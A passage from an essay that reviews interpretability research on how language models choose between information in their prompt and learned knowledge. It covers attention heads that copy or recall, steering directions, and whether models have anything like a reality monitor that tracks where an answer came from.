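Most of these experiments assume that the model should follow the passage. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the task instead in *Task Matters*. For each model, they collected answers that it consistently endorsed across reworded prompts. They then paired each question with one passage that agreed with the answer and two that contradicted it, one plausibly and one implausibly. For example, one implausible passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party.

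In one task, the model had only to copy the sentence that answered the question. In others, it had to answer from the passage alone, or ignore the passage and answer from what it already knew. The results for Qwen2.5-14B, a model with freely available weights, illustrate the pattern:

| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a sentence from the passage | 78 | 80 | 81 |
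| Answer from the passage alone | 87 | 70 | 42 |
| Ignore the passage | 77 | 26 | 48 |

The first row measures overlap with an acceptable sentence, and the other two give the percentage of exactly correct answers. Conflict made almost no difference to copying. In the second row, memory interfered when the model should have used only the passage, and in the third row, the passage interfered when the model should have used only memory. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.2 also had trouble ignoring a passage. Its accuracy was 89% when the passage agreed with its memory, 72% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 34% when the contradiction was plausible.

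More forceful instructions helped little. Mistral-7B ignored plausible contradictions 19% of the time under mild instructions and 23% of the time under instructions with "MUST" in capitals. However, the questions came from collections in which more than one answer is acceptable. For example, some residents of the village of Kodimunai fish and others work in IT or medicine, so a model that learned "fishing" and changes its answer when the prompt mentions the other jobs is not necessarily wrong.

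In another task, models had to combine the passage with their own knowledge, and the correct response was to select both the passage's answer and the one they had learned. When the passage contradicted that knowledge plausibly, none of the five open-weight models selected exactly that pair more than about 2% of the time. A system that tracked the source of each answer should do better, but the prompt didn't explicitly call for two competing answers, so the models may have misread the task.

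Memory can also affect how a model grades other models' work. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a passage recommended home treatments for toothache, including motor oil. GPT-4o was asked only to check whether an answer agreed with an answer key, which said that home treatment was possible. The answer agreed, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous.

### The same conflict in different words

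In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) studied how stable a model's preference for context or memory is. They tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters on 47,299 prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", covering 218 countries, and on smaller sets about books, companies, athletes and languages.

Larger models gave the learned answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory. This was partly because small models had learned fewer of the facts. Several couldn't name the author of any book in the set, even when nothing in the prompt contradicted the learned answer. Of the 31 models, 17 also gave the learned answer more often for countries that people write about more, but Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, did not. The further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant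 reduced the share of learned answers by 13 percentage points on average in the Qwen3 family, but raised it by 21 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral 3.

The wording of the prompt often mattered more than any of this. After a false sentence about a country's capital, Qwen3-14B gave the learned answer 0% of the time in the question-and-answer format. When the same false sentence was followed by "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name, it gave the learned answer 95% of the time. Repeating the false sentence once made every model in the older Pythia family favour it in at least 85% of prompts. Putting a paragraph of plant biology between the false sentence and the question raised the share of answers following the false sentence from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 39 percentage points in one of the Ministral models.

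Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context "is not a stable, model-level property". They gave all the models raw text and limited answers to ten tokens, so models that normally reason at length before answering might be more consistent in ordinary use. Even so, results from a single prompt format are weak evidence that a model relies on its context or its memory.

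They also tried denying the false answer, with sentences such as "The capital of Poland is not London". Pythia-12B, the largest of its family, favoured the named city in 51% of prompts when the sentence asserted it and 9% when the sentence denied it. The smallest Pythia model favoured it in 96% and 97% respectively, so it apparently responded to the city's name appearing in the prompt, regardless of what the sentence claimed.

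### Text in a prompt and the stubbornness of perception

Michel's robot stays disposed to believe that something red is present after it has learned otherwise. Some of the results above look similar, because text in the prompt still affected the answer when it should not have. GPT-5.2 often followed a plausible passage it had been told to ignore, and a name under the heading "Unrelated text" influenced Llama2-7B.

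The resemblance is fairly weak. Someone who sees a red dot doesn't stop seeing it because a question begins with "Of course", but that kind of rewording nearly reversed Qwen3-14B's answers. GPT-5.2's ability to ignore a passage also depended heavily on how plausible the passage was, whereas a visual illusion can persist even when the viewer knows it is implausible. In this respect, the passages worked more like testimony, which people discount when it is absurd or when the speaker has no authority. The disposition Michel describes also has a definite content, namely that something red is there. A model that favours "London" whether the prompt asserts or denies it tends to repeat a word, which is different from being disposed to believe what the prompt claims.

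The best reply is that a model may have a stable belief but express it differently depending on the prompt. A false sentence followed by a question could suggest a reading test, while "Of course" suggests common knowledge. People also answer differently when they think a question is about a story. If this is right, Qwen3-14B's reversal is little evidence of what the model believes. But then GPT-5.2's deference to plausible passages isn't good evidence of belief either. The behavioural evidence alone gives little support to belief control.

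### Choosing an answer without tracking its source

A model can favour one source over another without representing where its answers come from, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that memory adds 3 to the score for "Paris", a coherent passage adds 5 to the score for whichever city it supports, and a garbled passage adds 2. These numbers are invented, and the last column converts the scores to probabilities in the usual way, as if there were only two possible answers.

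| Prompt | Paris | Néma | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| Garbled passage for Néma | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| Coherent passage for Néma | 3 | 5 | 12% |
| One coherent passage for each | 8 | 5 | 95% |
| One for Paris, two for Néma | 8 | 10 | 12% |

This system gives its remembered answer when the passage is garbled, follows a coherent passage, and returns to the remembered answer when a second passage supports it. Roughly the same findings gave models a reputation for being stubborn, receptive and biased towards what they already believed. Yet the system only adds up the support for each answer and compares the totals, which doesn't require recording whether the support came from memory or from a passage.

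The calculation predicts that two passages for each city have the same effect as one for each, but in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, ChatGPT's memorization ratio rose from 43% to 63%. The calculation also leaves out the order of the passages. A more elaborate rule could account for both the increase and the order without representing the source of either answer.

A model could also follow an instruction like "Use only the passage" without monitoring. The instruction could strengthen the attention heads that copy from the prompt, or weaken components that recall facts.

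Longpre and colleagues found that, after a name swap, their model was less confident on about 74% of questions from its training set. An equally simple explanation is that the first answer automatically loses probability when a second gains support, as it does between the first two rows of the table. Lower confidence could be a useful warning to users, but it needn't mean that the model has detected a disagreement between its sources.

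Fouilhé and colleagues also converted the residual stream after each layer into provisional scores. In every model family, a clear preference between the learned answer and the one in the prompt appeared only in the second half of the layers. This shows roughly where one answer starts to score higher, but not that the model represents that answer as coming from the prompt or from memory.

### A model trained to label its answers

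Labelling each answer with its source would seem to be better evidence of monitoring. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained a version of T5 to give two answers to every question, one labelled "contextual" and the other "parametric". One training question was which country borders both Belarus and Romania. With the original passage, the correct answer was "Ukraine" under both labels. When the researchers replaced "Ukraine" with "Brazil" in the passage, the correct contextual answer became "Brazil" and the parametric answer stayed "Ukraine". With an empty or irrelevant passage, the correct contextual answer was "unanswerable".

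After training, the model gave the correct contextual answer for 85% of altered passages and the same answer under both labels for only 18%. Leaving the empty and irrelevant passages out of training raised that overlap to 92%, and leaving out the altered passages instead raised it to almost 100%. The separation between the two answers therefore depended on training with both groups of passages, not just on having two labels to fill.

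The meaning of the parametric label is less clear. In one example, Neeman and colleagues asked the trained model to name a man on the television show *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*. When the passage named Jonathan Cheban, the parametric answer was Scott Disick. When they changed the name in the passage to Jason Momoa, the parametric answer became Kanye West. The weights had not changed, so the supposed answer from memory must have depended on the context. The context can also influence the parametric answer indirectly, because the model writes its contextual answer first and can read it while producing the parametric one.

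The training never required the model to detect where an answer came from. The correct parametric answer was always the original answer in the dataset, whether or not the model had learned it beforehand. The model practised writing "unanswerable" under the contextual label but not under the parametric one. It could therefore do well by learning to copy the passage's answer into one slot and put the usual answer in the other. This skill is useful, and it shows that a model can often produce both answers after reading a conflicting passage, but it doesn't show that the model can tell where either answer came from.

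A better test would hold the answer constant. Researchers could give the model a passage containing a fact it has never learned and check whether it leaves the parametric label blank. They could then train the model on that fact and repeat the question with the same passage. A model that tracks the sources of its answers should put the answer under both labels only the second time. *DisentQA* discouraged this behavior in training by rewarding the model for giving the same answer under both labels whenever the passage was accurate.

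## Attention heads that copy from the prompt and heads that recall

A model can answer "Paris" because the word is in its prompt or because it learned the fact in training, and the answer looks the same either way. Researchers have traced how the network produces each kind of answer. Most of this work concerns attention heads, since only they can carry information from earlier positions to the one where the model predicts the next token. A monitor that distinguishes copied from recalled results would be of little use if copying and recall were fully separate systems, but more useful if both wrote into the same vector in the same form.

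### From a false sentence to an answer

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, studied how GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, answers prompts such as "The capital of France is London. Q: What is the capital of France? A:". They disabled attention or feed-forward blocks in a few neighbouring layers, at one part of the prompt at a time, and measured how this changed the probability of the model's answer.

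Their results suggest three stages. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add information to the vectors of the words in the prompt. Disabling feed-forward blocks changes the answer a lot in early layers and hardly at all in late ones. Attention heads then carry the question to the final position, first the relation ("capital") and then the subject ("France"). From about the middle of the network onwards, heads also bring the possible answers to that position.

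To study the last stage, Jin and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to particular words. When the model gave the learned answer, blocking attention to the false city made that answer more likely, while blocking attention to the country's name in the false sentence made it less likely. So the learned answer also depends on a word in the prompt. A head attends to "France" and adds something that favours "Paris".

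Some heads can convert a country's name into its capital themselves. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, a 2024 paper on GPT-2 small, describes a head that favours the names of capital cities, often including the right one, when it receives only the initial vector for a country's name. Another head in the same model passes the country's name on without converting it.

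Copying is simpler, because the head attends to "London" and raises the score of "London". Both kinds of head attend to the prompt, so where a head attends doesn't show which kind it is. The difference is whether the head raises the score of the word it attends to or of another word that training has associated with that word.

### Reversing a single head

The final vector is a sum of what the components have added to it, which makes it possible to calculate each head's contribution. Write u_t for the vector that the model uses to score token t. Leaving aside some rescaling, the lead of "Paris" over "London" is:

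s_Paris − s_London = Σ (u_Paris − u_London) · c

where the sum runs over everything, c, that the components have added at the final position, along with the vector that was there at the start. A head with a positive term favours "Paris", and one with a negative term favours "London".

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used this method on Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads. They paired 248 countries with the wrong capitals to make almost 63,000 prompts. The model gave the prompt's city 26% of the time and the learned capital 43% of the time. One head in layer 15 consistently favoured learned capitals. When they multiplied its value vectors (the information it passes on) by −0.7, the model gave the prompt's city 86% of the time and the learned capital 4% of the time.

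That is a large effect for one head. But the multiplier was negative, so the head made the words it normally promotes less likely, which could change the answer even if other heads did most of the recalling. Strengthening the same head raised the share of learned capitals only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention may not be enough, since earlier work found that feed-forward blocks store much of what a model has learned.

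The head's weights mostly favoured geographical words. On a dataset of facts about many subjects, such as which company developed a product, the same adjustment made both the learned answer and the prompt's answer less common. A component that marked information as remembered should work for any subject, so this head more likely supplies geographical knowledge.

### Removing groups of heads

Changing one head also changes the input to every later head, which makes it hard to tell how much the first head contributed. Jin and colleagues dealt with this by using path patching, which takes three runs:

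1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Run it again with "London" replaced by a placeholder, and record the outputs again.
3. Return to the original prompt and hold every head at its output from the first run, except the head under study, which gets its output from the second.

The head's importance for the prompt's answer is how much the lead of "London" over "Paris" shrinks from the first run to the third. Suppose the probabilities are 0.60 for "London" and 0.30 for "Paris" in the first run, and 0.45 and 0.40 in the third. The lead falls from 0.30 to 0.05, so the head's importance is 0.25. A similar procedure finds the heads that matter for the learned answer.

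Jin and colleagues then removed heads by setting their outputs to zero. Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, removing heads that worked against the learned capital raised its share of answers from 49.7% to 93.7% on average. Removing heads that worked against the prompt's city raised that city's share from 50.3% to 88.8%. This is better evidence of two routes than reversing a head, because a head with zero output cannot favor either answer. Removing heads was also far more effective than instructing the model to rely on memory. In GPT-2 XL, the instruction reduced the share of learned capitals from 59% to 13%, while removing heads raised it to 98%.

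Jin and colleagues chose the heads using only facts about capital cities, then tested removing them on other kinds of fact. In GPT-2 XL, the share of learned answers rose from 42% to 74% for official languages but only from 42% to 53% for continents. They call the heads universal, which seems too strong for results that vary this much.

One of their experiments nearly holds the answer constant while changing its source. They gave GPT-2 XL a true sentence about a country's capital followed by a false one, and it chose the true capital 97.6% of the time. When they cut off words as before, they found that the model was now mainly copying the capital from the true sentence, not retrieving it through the country's name. With only the false sentence in the prompt, the model had relied on recall for the same answer.

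Jin and colleagues infer that attention includes a mechanism for distinguishing internal from external knowledge and selecting between them, but their results can be explained without one. A head that copies "Paris" can do so whenever the word appears in the prompt, whether or not the model could also recall the answer. Recall may then matter less simply because copying already gives "Paris" enough support.

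### Heads that retrieve from long documents

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied copying without a knowledge conflict in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated document and asked the model about it. One such sentence said that the best way to enjoy a sunny day in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. They counted a head as retrieving a token if the head attended to that token more than any other, the token was in the hidden sentence, and the model wrote it next.

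In models from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads retrieved at least a tenth of the hidden sentence on average. Disabling the 50 most active ones brought every tested model's score below 50, while disabling random heads lowered scores much less. With some of them disabled, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With all of them disabled, it recommended something else, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

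Disabling these heads in Mistral-7B had little effect when the model answered exam questions and maths problems directly. Wu and colleagues attribute this to stored knowledge. The result suggests that copying can break down while recall still works. The reverse may also be possible. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites experiments in which models lost information from the context because either copying heads failed to retain it or feed-forward blocks overwrote it with learned information.

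### Favouring the learned answer by suppressing the other

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favoured the false answer over the true one in 96% of cases. Two of its attention heads supplied about 70% of the heads' total contribution against the false answer. These two heads attended mainly to the false answer and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of the true answer.

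When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to the false answer by five, the true answer beat the false one in 50% of cases instead of 4%. Adjusting three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the figure from 30% to 50%. A model can therefore switch to the learned answer because the competing answer weakens, without recalling the learned one more strongly.

This looks somewhat like what a reality monitor would do, since the heads work against a claim in the prompt. But earlier research had found that the same two heads generally suppress copying in GPT-2 small. They may lower a word's score because it has appeared before, whether or not the claim containing it is true. Researchers could test this by changing the first sentence to say that Apple developed the iPhone. If the heads lower the score of "Apple" just as much, they are not assessing the claim.

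Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments and confirmed most of the main findings for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. But they found that even without the false sentence, GPT-2 small's top answer was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. For the rest, the model had no clear learned answer for the prompt to contradict. After they removed the faulty prompts, the adjustment still raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

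More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers and electronics, and nearly all of these asked which company made a product. The product's name often began with the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". A model could answer these correctly by copying part of the name, so some answers counted as recall may not have required it. For most other subjects, the false answer usually still scored higher than the true one after the adjustment.

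Changing the second sentence to a question worked about as well as adjusting the heads, raising the share of true answers to 50%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most recent of the three models, adjusting the most influential heads raised the share only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues think the work may be spread over more heads in this model, or their method may have missed the important ones. Either way, results from GPT-2 don't reliably show which heads matter in newer models.

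### Heads whose effect depends on the prompt

Jin and colleagues' results suggest a division between memory heads and context heads. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether a head keeps the same role when the conflict changes. They gave Google's Gemma-2B either one false sentence about a country's capital or a paragraph of coherent evidence for the false answer. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer when the prompt contained only the false sentence, with changes in percentage points.

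| Head removed | Change after one false sentence | Change after a false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 |

All four heads work against the prompt's answer after a single sentence, as memory heads should, but the last two support it after a paragraph. A head's role may be more stable across smaller changes than this. Still, a head that switches roles this way can't be used as a fixed sign that an answer came from the prompt or from memory.

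Removing several heads together was also less effective than their separate effects would suggest. With a false paragraph in the prompt, the probability of the learned answer was 0.03. It rose to 0.12 when Li and colleagues removed the head whose removal raised it most, and to 0.24 when they removed the top three, but only to 0.14 when they removed the top ten. They think removing earlier heads changes the input to later ones, which then behave differently.

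They also worked out mathematically how a single head could both copy and recall. Their simplified transformer has two layers with one head each. The head in the second layer can attend to a word it should copy, with attention score C₁, or to the subject of a learned fact, with score C₂. Its output weights have strength C₃ for copying and C₄ for recall. Attention turns scores into exponentials, so the model recalls the learned answer if

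exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

and otherwise copies. Suppose that C₁ is 2, C₂ is 1, C₃ is 1 and C₄ is 2. The two sides are about 7.4 and 5.4, so the model copies. If C₁ falls to 1.5, the left side falls to about 4.5 and the model recalls.

Li and colleagues show that ordinary training can produce such a head under simplifying assumptions. Their result shows how one set of weights could use both sources, and select between them, without any record of where the answer came from. It doesn't establish that the heads in Gemma work the same way.

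### Partly separate routes into one vector

Researchers can weaken one route and leave the other working, at least in some models and for some kinds of fact. The routes still overlap, since some heads affect both and recall itself starts from words in the prompt. For the shared code condition, though, the form in which the heads deliver the information matters most.

In GPT-2 XL, heads add most of the candidate answers between layers 24 and 48. Many later components therefore receive the copied and recalled answers in one vector, well before the model computes its final scores. Yu and colleagues' calculation also measures both kinds of contribution along the same directions. A head that adds 2 to the score of "Paris" by copying has the same effect on that score as one that adds 2 by recalling. As in the mixing model of human perception, one cannot tell from the sum how much came from each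 source.

The argument from reuse of one system therefore applies at least partly to transformers, because separate routes for copying and recall do not remove the need for a monitor if both deliver their output to the same place in the same form.

The evidence that both kinds of head write their answers in the same form is incomplete, because this calculation captures only the part of a head's output that affects the scores of the two answers. Even in GPT-2 small, each vector in the residual stream has 768 numbers, so a copying head could add "Paris" along with something else that affects neither score but lets later layers detect that the word was copied.

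Researchers could test this by recording what the copying heads add when "Paris" is in the prompt, then substituting it, at matched strength, for what the recalling heads add when "Paris" is absent. If the later layers responded in the same way, that would be strong evidence for a shared code. If the model became more likely to report that the text had named the capital, the contributions must carry some information about their source. None of the experiments above made this substitution. The shared code condition looks partly satisfied so far, because the two sources clearly compete in one vector, but it isn't known whether later layers can process one as if it were the other.

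### Whether a difference of route is an origin signal

A model can answer "Paris" by copying the word from the prompt or by recalling it from its parameters. Because the answer is the same either way, the model can use the difference between these routes only if they leave different traces.

The origin signal condition, taken literally, is easy to meet. In Jin and colleagues' experiment with a true and a false sentence, the heads' activity appears to vary with the source of an answer even when the answer is the same. Researchers can inspect which heads were active and where they attended, but later layers receive only what the heads added to the residual stream. These differences are therefore useful to a monitor inside the model only if they also change the heads' output.

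There is some evidence that a model's final vector carries information about which heads are copying from the prompt. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the set of heads that copy from a document changes from token to token. In Llama 3.1 8B, 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at least once, but only about 13 did so at a time. They also trained a probe to predict, from the final vector alone, which heads were retrieving. Across five models, its F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.80 and 0.86.

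This shows that the final vector carries information related to the route, but that information may really be about the word the model is about to write. The vector determines that word, and different heads may tend to retrieve different words, so a probe could predict the heads from the word. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare cases in which the model copies and recalls the same word. The probe also used the vector after the last layer, when it only has to be converted into scores, so no layer could use what the probe found there. The same information may be present earlier, where later layers could use it.

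A failure to retrieve might provide another cue. When the models in Wu and colleagues' experiments made up an answer, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the text, which probably carries little information. Later layers could in principle detect that the heads had retrieved nothing useful from the document and treat the answer as less reliable. This cue would be closer to those in Michel's theory than a "memory" label would be, but the experiments did not test whether any later layer responds to it.

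Even a reliable record of whether a word was copied or recalled would not match the distinction in Lau and Michel's theory. Wu and colleagues found that disabling retrieval heads did much more harm when Mistral-7B wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, apparently because its reasoning depended on looking back at the question and at earlier steps. These heads can copy the model's words as well as the user's, so a monitor that relied on this record would classify the model's own earlier guess as information from outside.

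## Directions in the activations that switch a model between prompt and memory

A direction in a model's residual stream is a fixed pattern of change across all the numbers at a position, and a vector's value along that direction measures how much of the pattern it contains. If a language model had a reality monitor, its output could be a value along a direction, high for answers the model has read and low for answers it has supplied itself. Researchers have found directions that change whether a model answers from its prompt or its memory. Establishing what such a direction represents is harder, because it could also track what the user wants or how believable the prompt is.

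### Instructions to use or ignore the prompt

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false paragraph, a question about it, and an instruction either to use only the paragraph or to ignore it. One paragraph described Bamako as the capital of Lima, and the model had to complete "Bamako, the capital of". The correct completion was "Lima" if the instruction was to use the paragraph and "Mali" if it was to ignore it.

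They scored the models by pair accuracy, which counts an example as correct only if the model obeys both instructions. For N examples,

PairAcc = (1/N) Σ a_i · b_i

where a_i is 1 if the model gives the paragraph's answer under the instruction to use it, b_i is 1 if the model gives the learned answer under the instruction to ignore it, and both are otherwise 0. A model that always copied would get half of the individual answers right but score zero. After further training on about 2,000 examples, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 scored between 85% and 95%.

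To find out where the instruction takes effect, the researchers ran a model on a source prompt and a target prompt. They then repeated the target run with the attention outputs at the final position replaced, in some layers, by those from the source run. The two prompts differed in one respect at a time:

| What differs | Source prompt and answer | Target prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Text gives London, ignore it: Paris | Text gives London, use it: London |
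| Learned answer | Question about France, ignore the text: Paris | Question about Italy, ignore the text: Rome |
| Answer in the text | Text gives London, use it: London | Text gives Rome, use it: Rome |

Replacing the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, between the answer it had learned and the answer in the text. When the switch was towards the text, the text's answer became likely only after layer 24. Minder and colleagues infer that the middle layers record which source to use and that later layers fetch the corresponding answer.

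### One number in one layer

Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction, u, in the residual stream after layer 16. If u has length one, any vector h splits into its part along u and a remainder r:

h = r + (u · h) u

They trained the direction u on pairs of prompts, a source and a target, that differed only in the instruction. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained u so that replacing the target prompt's value along u with the source prompt's would make the model give the source prompt's answer. They then deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the value by hand, to 6 for answering from the text and −6 for answering from memory.

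Setting this one number gave the trained model a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for written instructions. In the ordinary chat version of Llama, which lacked the extra training, steering along the same direction gave 73%, well above that model's score with written instructions. Steering the base model, which has had no training as an assistant, gave 0% with no examples in the prompt, but with ten examples it worked better than written instructions. Across versions of Llama, pair accuracy correlated at 0.908 with how far apart the two instructions pushed the value along u. Gemma 2 and Mistral have similar directions.

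The transfer to other versions suggests that the extra training used a direction that was already there. Minder and colleagues call this direction fundamental to how models choose between context and memory. That may be too broad, since both the training and the steering worked best when the model could copy its answer directly. In their arithmetic examples, a prompt might state that 5 + 1 = 8 and ask for (5 + 1)/2, so the model must work out 4 from the false statement. Models were generally worse at this than at repeating an answer in the prompt.

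Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, found a direction without using instructions. They gave a small version of Qwen2.5 false passages about facts it knew. The direction was the model's average activation when it followed the passage minus its average when it followed its memory. Adding this direction raised the share of answers from the passage from 47% to 57%, while random directions of the same size had almost no effect. The model's answers without a passage changed little, so the steering had not simply damaged its memory. Subtracting the direction from a version trained to follow passages lowered the share to 43%, compared with 70% for a random direction, and also made the model less likely to commit to either answer.

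Researchers can also steer with several directions at once. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They identified features that predicted which source the model would follow, then subtracted those for one source and added those for the other. On name-swapped questions from Longpre and colleagues, steering Llama 3 8B towards memory raised the share of learned answers from 27% to 48%, while steering it towards the context raised the share of passage answers from 43% to 78%. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) also reports that copying is easier to induce than recall. One likely reason is that the answer to copy is always in the prompt, whereas steering can't supply a fact the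 model never learned.

### A direction can work without the model using it

Steering shows that a model's output responds to changes along a direction, but not that the model ordinarily uses that direction to choose between prompt and memory. Gupta and Gupta list "interpretability illusions" among the limitations of such methods.

Suppose one number in the activations, a, is 1 when the model is told to ignore the prompt and 0 when it is told to use it, but no later layer responds to a. Another number, b, would push the model towards memory if it rose, but it is 0 in every ordinary run. Now take a direction that points equally along a and b. The source prompt has the values (1, 0) and the target prompt has (0, 0). Giving the target the source's value along this direction changes its values to (0.5, 0.5), and the answer changes because b is no longer 0. The model doesn't normally use b to follow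 the instruction, but a researcher might conclude that it uses this direction, because the value along it differs with the instruction and changing that value changes the answer.

Minder and colleagues' method could find such a direction because it searches for whatever changes the answer. The high correlation with accuracy doesn't rule this out, since *a* also varies with the instruction. Taking the difference between two averages is safer in this respect. In the example, that difference is (1, 0), so steering along it would leave *b* at zero and have no effect. But researchers often add several times the natural difference, which may push the activations well outside their normal range. A better test is to swap values that the model itself produces.

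### The same claim as a fact and as a rumour

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, kept a false claim the same and varied how much authority the prompt gave it. In one prompt the grass was "definitely purple", and in another this was an "unverified rumor". They then asked the model what colour the grass was and compared its scores for 12 colours.

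To find a direction for authority, they used prompts in which the claim was true. The context and the model's memory therefore supported the same answer, and only the stated authority varied. The direction was the difference between the average activations:

d = μ_high − μ_low

In Qwen2.5-7B, adding four times this difference to low-authority prompts raised how often the model followed the false claim from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times the difference from high-authority prompts lowered it from 90% to 6%. A random vector of the same length had a smaller effect. When the researchers checked all 12 colours, the one in the prompt gained most in 76% of examples, so the direction mainly favours whichever colour the prompt supports.

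Directions based on four features of the prompt also worked on each other's prompts: the wording of the claim, the credibility of its source, the evidence cited for it and the number of people who agreed with it. The direction for expressed personal confidence, however, had little effect. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" in the prompt also altered the model's choices by only about one percentage point.

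### Exchanging natural values

Shih and colleagues next took pairs of prompts that made the same false claim with different levels of authority. They replaced the low-authority prompt's value along the direction with the high-authority prompt's value, left the rest of the activation vector unchanged, and then did the reverse. They made the swap at eight layers in each run because swapping at a single layer had less effect.

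Write p_H and p_L for the rates at which the model follows high-authority and low-authority claims. After the exchange, p_L←H is the rate for low-authority prompts with high-authority values, and p_H←L is the rate for the reverse. The researchers reported the gap closure:

G = [(p_L←H − p_L) + (p_H − p_H←L)] / (p_H − p_L)

This measure is easy to misread because it adds the effects of two exchanges but divides by only one gap. In the table, the rates before the exchange, 0.90 and 0.14, come from the steering experiment, and the rates after it are invented.

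| Result of the exchange | Low-authority rate | High-authority rate | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Partial effect | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| The rates meet | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1 |
| The rates trade places | 0.90 | 0.14 | 2 |

In the second row, the two changes are 0.26 each. They add up to 0.52, which is 68% of the original gap of 0.76. If the values along the direction accounted for the whole effect of authority, exchanging them should swap the two rates, which would be a gap closure of 200%. A closure of 68% is about a third of that full reversal.

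The actual gap closure was 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B. Exchanges along random directions had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because activations may hardly vary along random directions. Shih and colleagues also used control directions that matched the natural variation in the activations. In Qwen, the authority direction had a much larger effect than these controls. In Llama, its effect was only 1.2 times that of the strongest control of one type, and in OLMo the difference was marginal. This is good evidence that Qwen normally uses something along this direction when choosing an answer, and weaker evidence for the other two models.

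The researchers tried to account for the rest of the effect by swapping values along more directions. On held-out facts about colour, going from one direction to four raised the gap closure in Qwen from about 0.65 to 1.67, most of a full reversal. However, directions built after shuffling the authority labels often did just as well. With two directions, all 99 shuffled versions matched or beat the real one. The extra directions clearly influence the choice, but they may have little to do with authority.

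### Reusing a direction on other facts

In another task, the prompts made claims about what objects were made of. On this task, the direction from the colour task closed 9% of the authority gap, compared with 57% for a direction learned from prompts about materials and 4% for the strongest control. On the colour task, the materials direction closed 21% of the gap, compared with 74% for the colour direction in the same comparison.

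Shih and colleagues then kept the materials direction and inserted values measured on colour prompts. This closed 68% of the gap, compared with 8% when they broke the link between the values and authority. They conclude that authority values can transfer between tasks even when directions transfer poorly.

The transfer from the colour task to the materials task is weak evidence that the model represents authority in the same way for both. The average value for each level of authority worked about as well as values from individual prompts, so the transfer requires only that a typical high value on the colour task also be fairly high on the scale for materials. Each value is only a number, and its effect depends on the direction along which the researchers insert it.

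Weak reuse also makes the authority direction less convincing as a reality monitor. Lau and Michel's monitor serves a general belief system, so its outputs would probably take the same form for colours and materials. The model may still have a shared representation that is too complicated for a single direction to capture, as Shih and colleagues acknowledge, but nobody has yet found one in these experiments.

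### Information that a probe can read and the model may not use

Facts about states and countries give the clearest example of the difference between decodable information and information that affects the output. Shih and colleagues learned a direction from one set of facts and used it to classify prompts about the other as high or low in authority. Their score was the probability that a random high-authority prompt would have a higher value along the direction than a random low-authority one, where chance is 0.5 and perfect classification is 1. Scores were between 0.995 and 1 across all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B.

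Exchanging values along the direction, one layer at a time, affected the model's choices by at most 0.014 for one pairing and 0.038 for the other. These effects are much smaller than one would expect from the classification scores alone.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose a component in a later layer responds to a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, w · h. If researchers change the value along a direction s by an amount δ, the component's input changes by

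δ (w · s)

A component with input weights w doesn't respond to a change along direction s if w · s is zero, even if s separates high-authority from low-authority prompts well. A probe can still detect the difference because researchers choose its weights to separate the prompts as clearly as possible, whereas the later layers' weights come from the model's training. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that a model's output is sensitive to relatively few directions, and that these vary with the context. Much of what a probe can read may therefore lie along directions that hardly affect the output in a given context.

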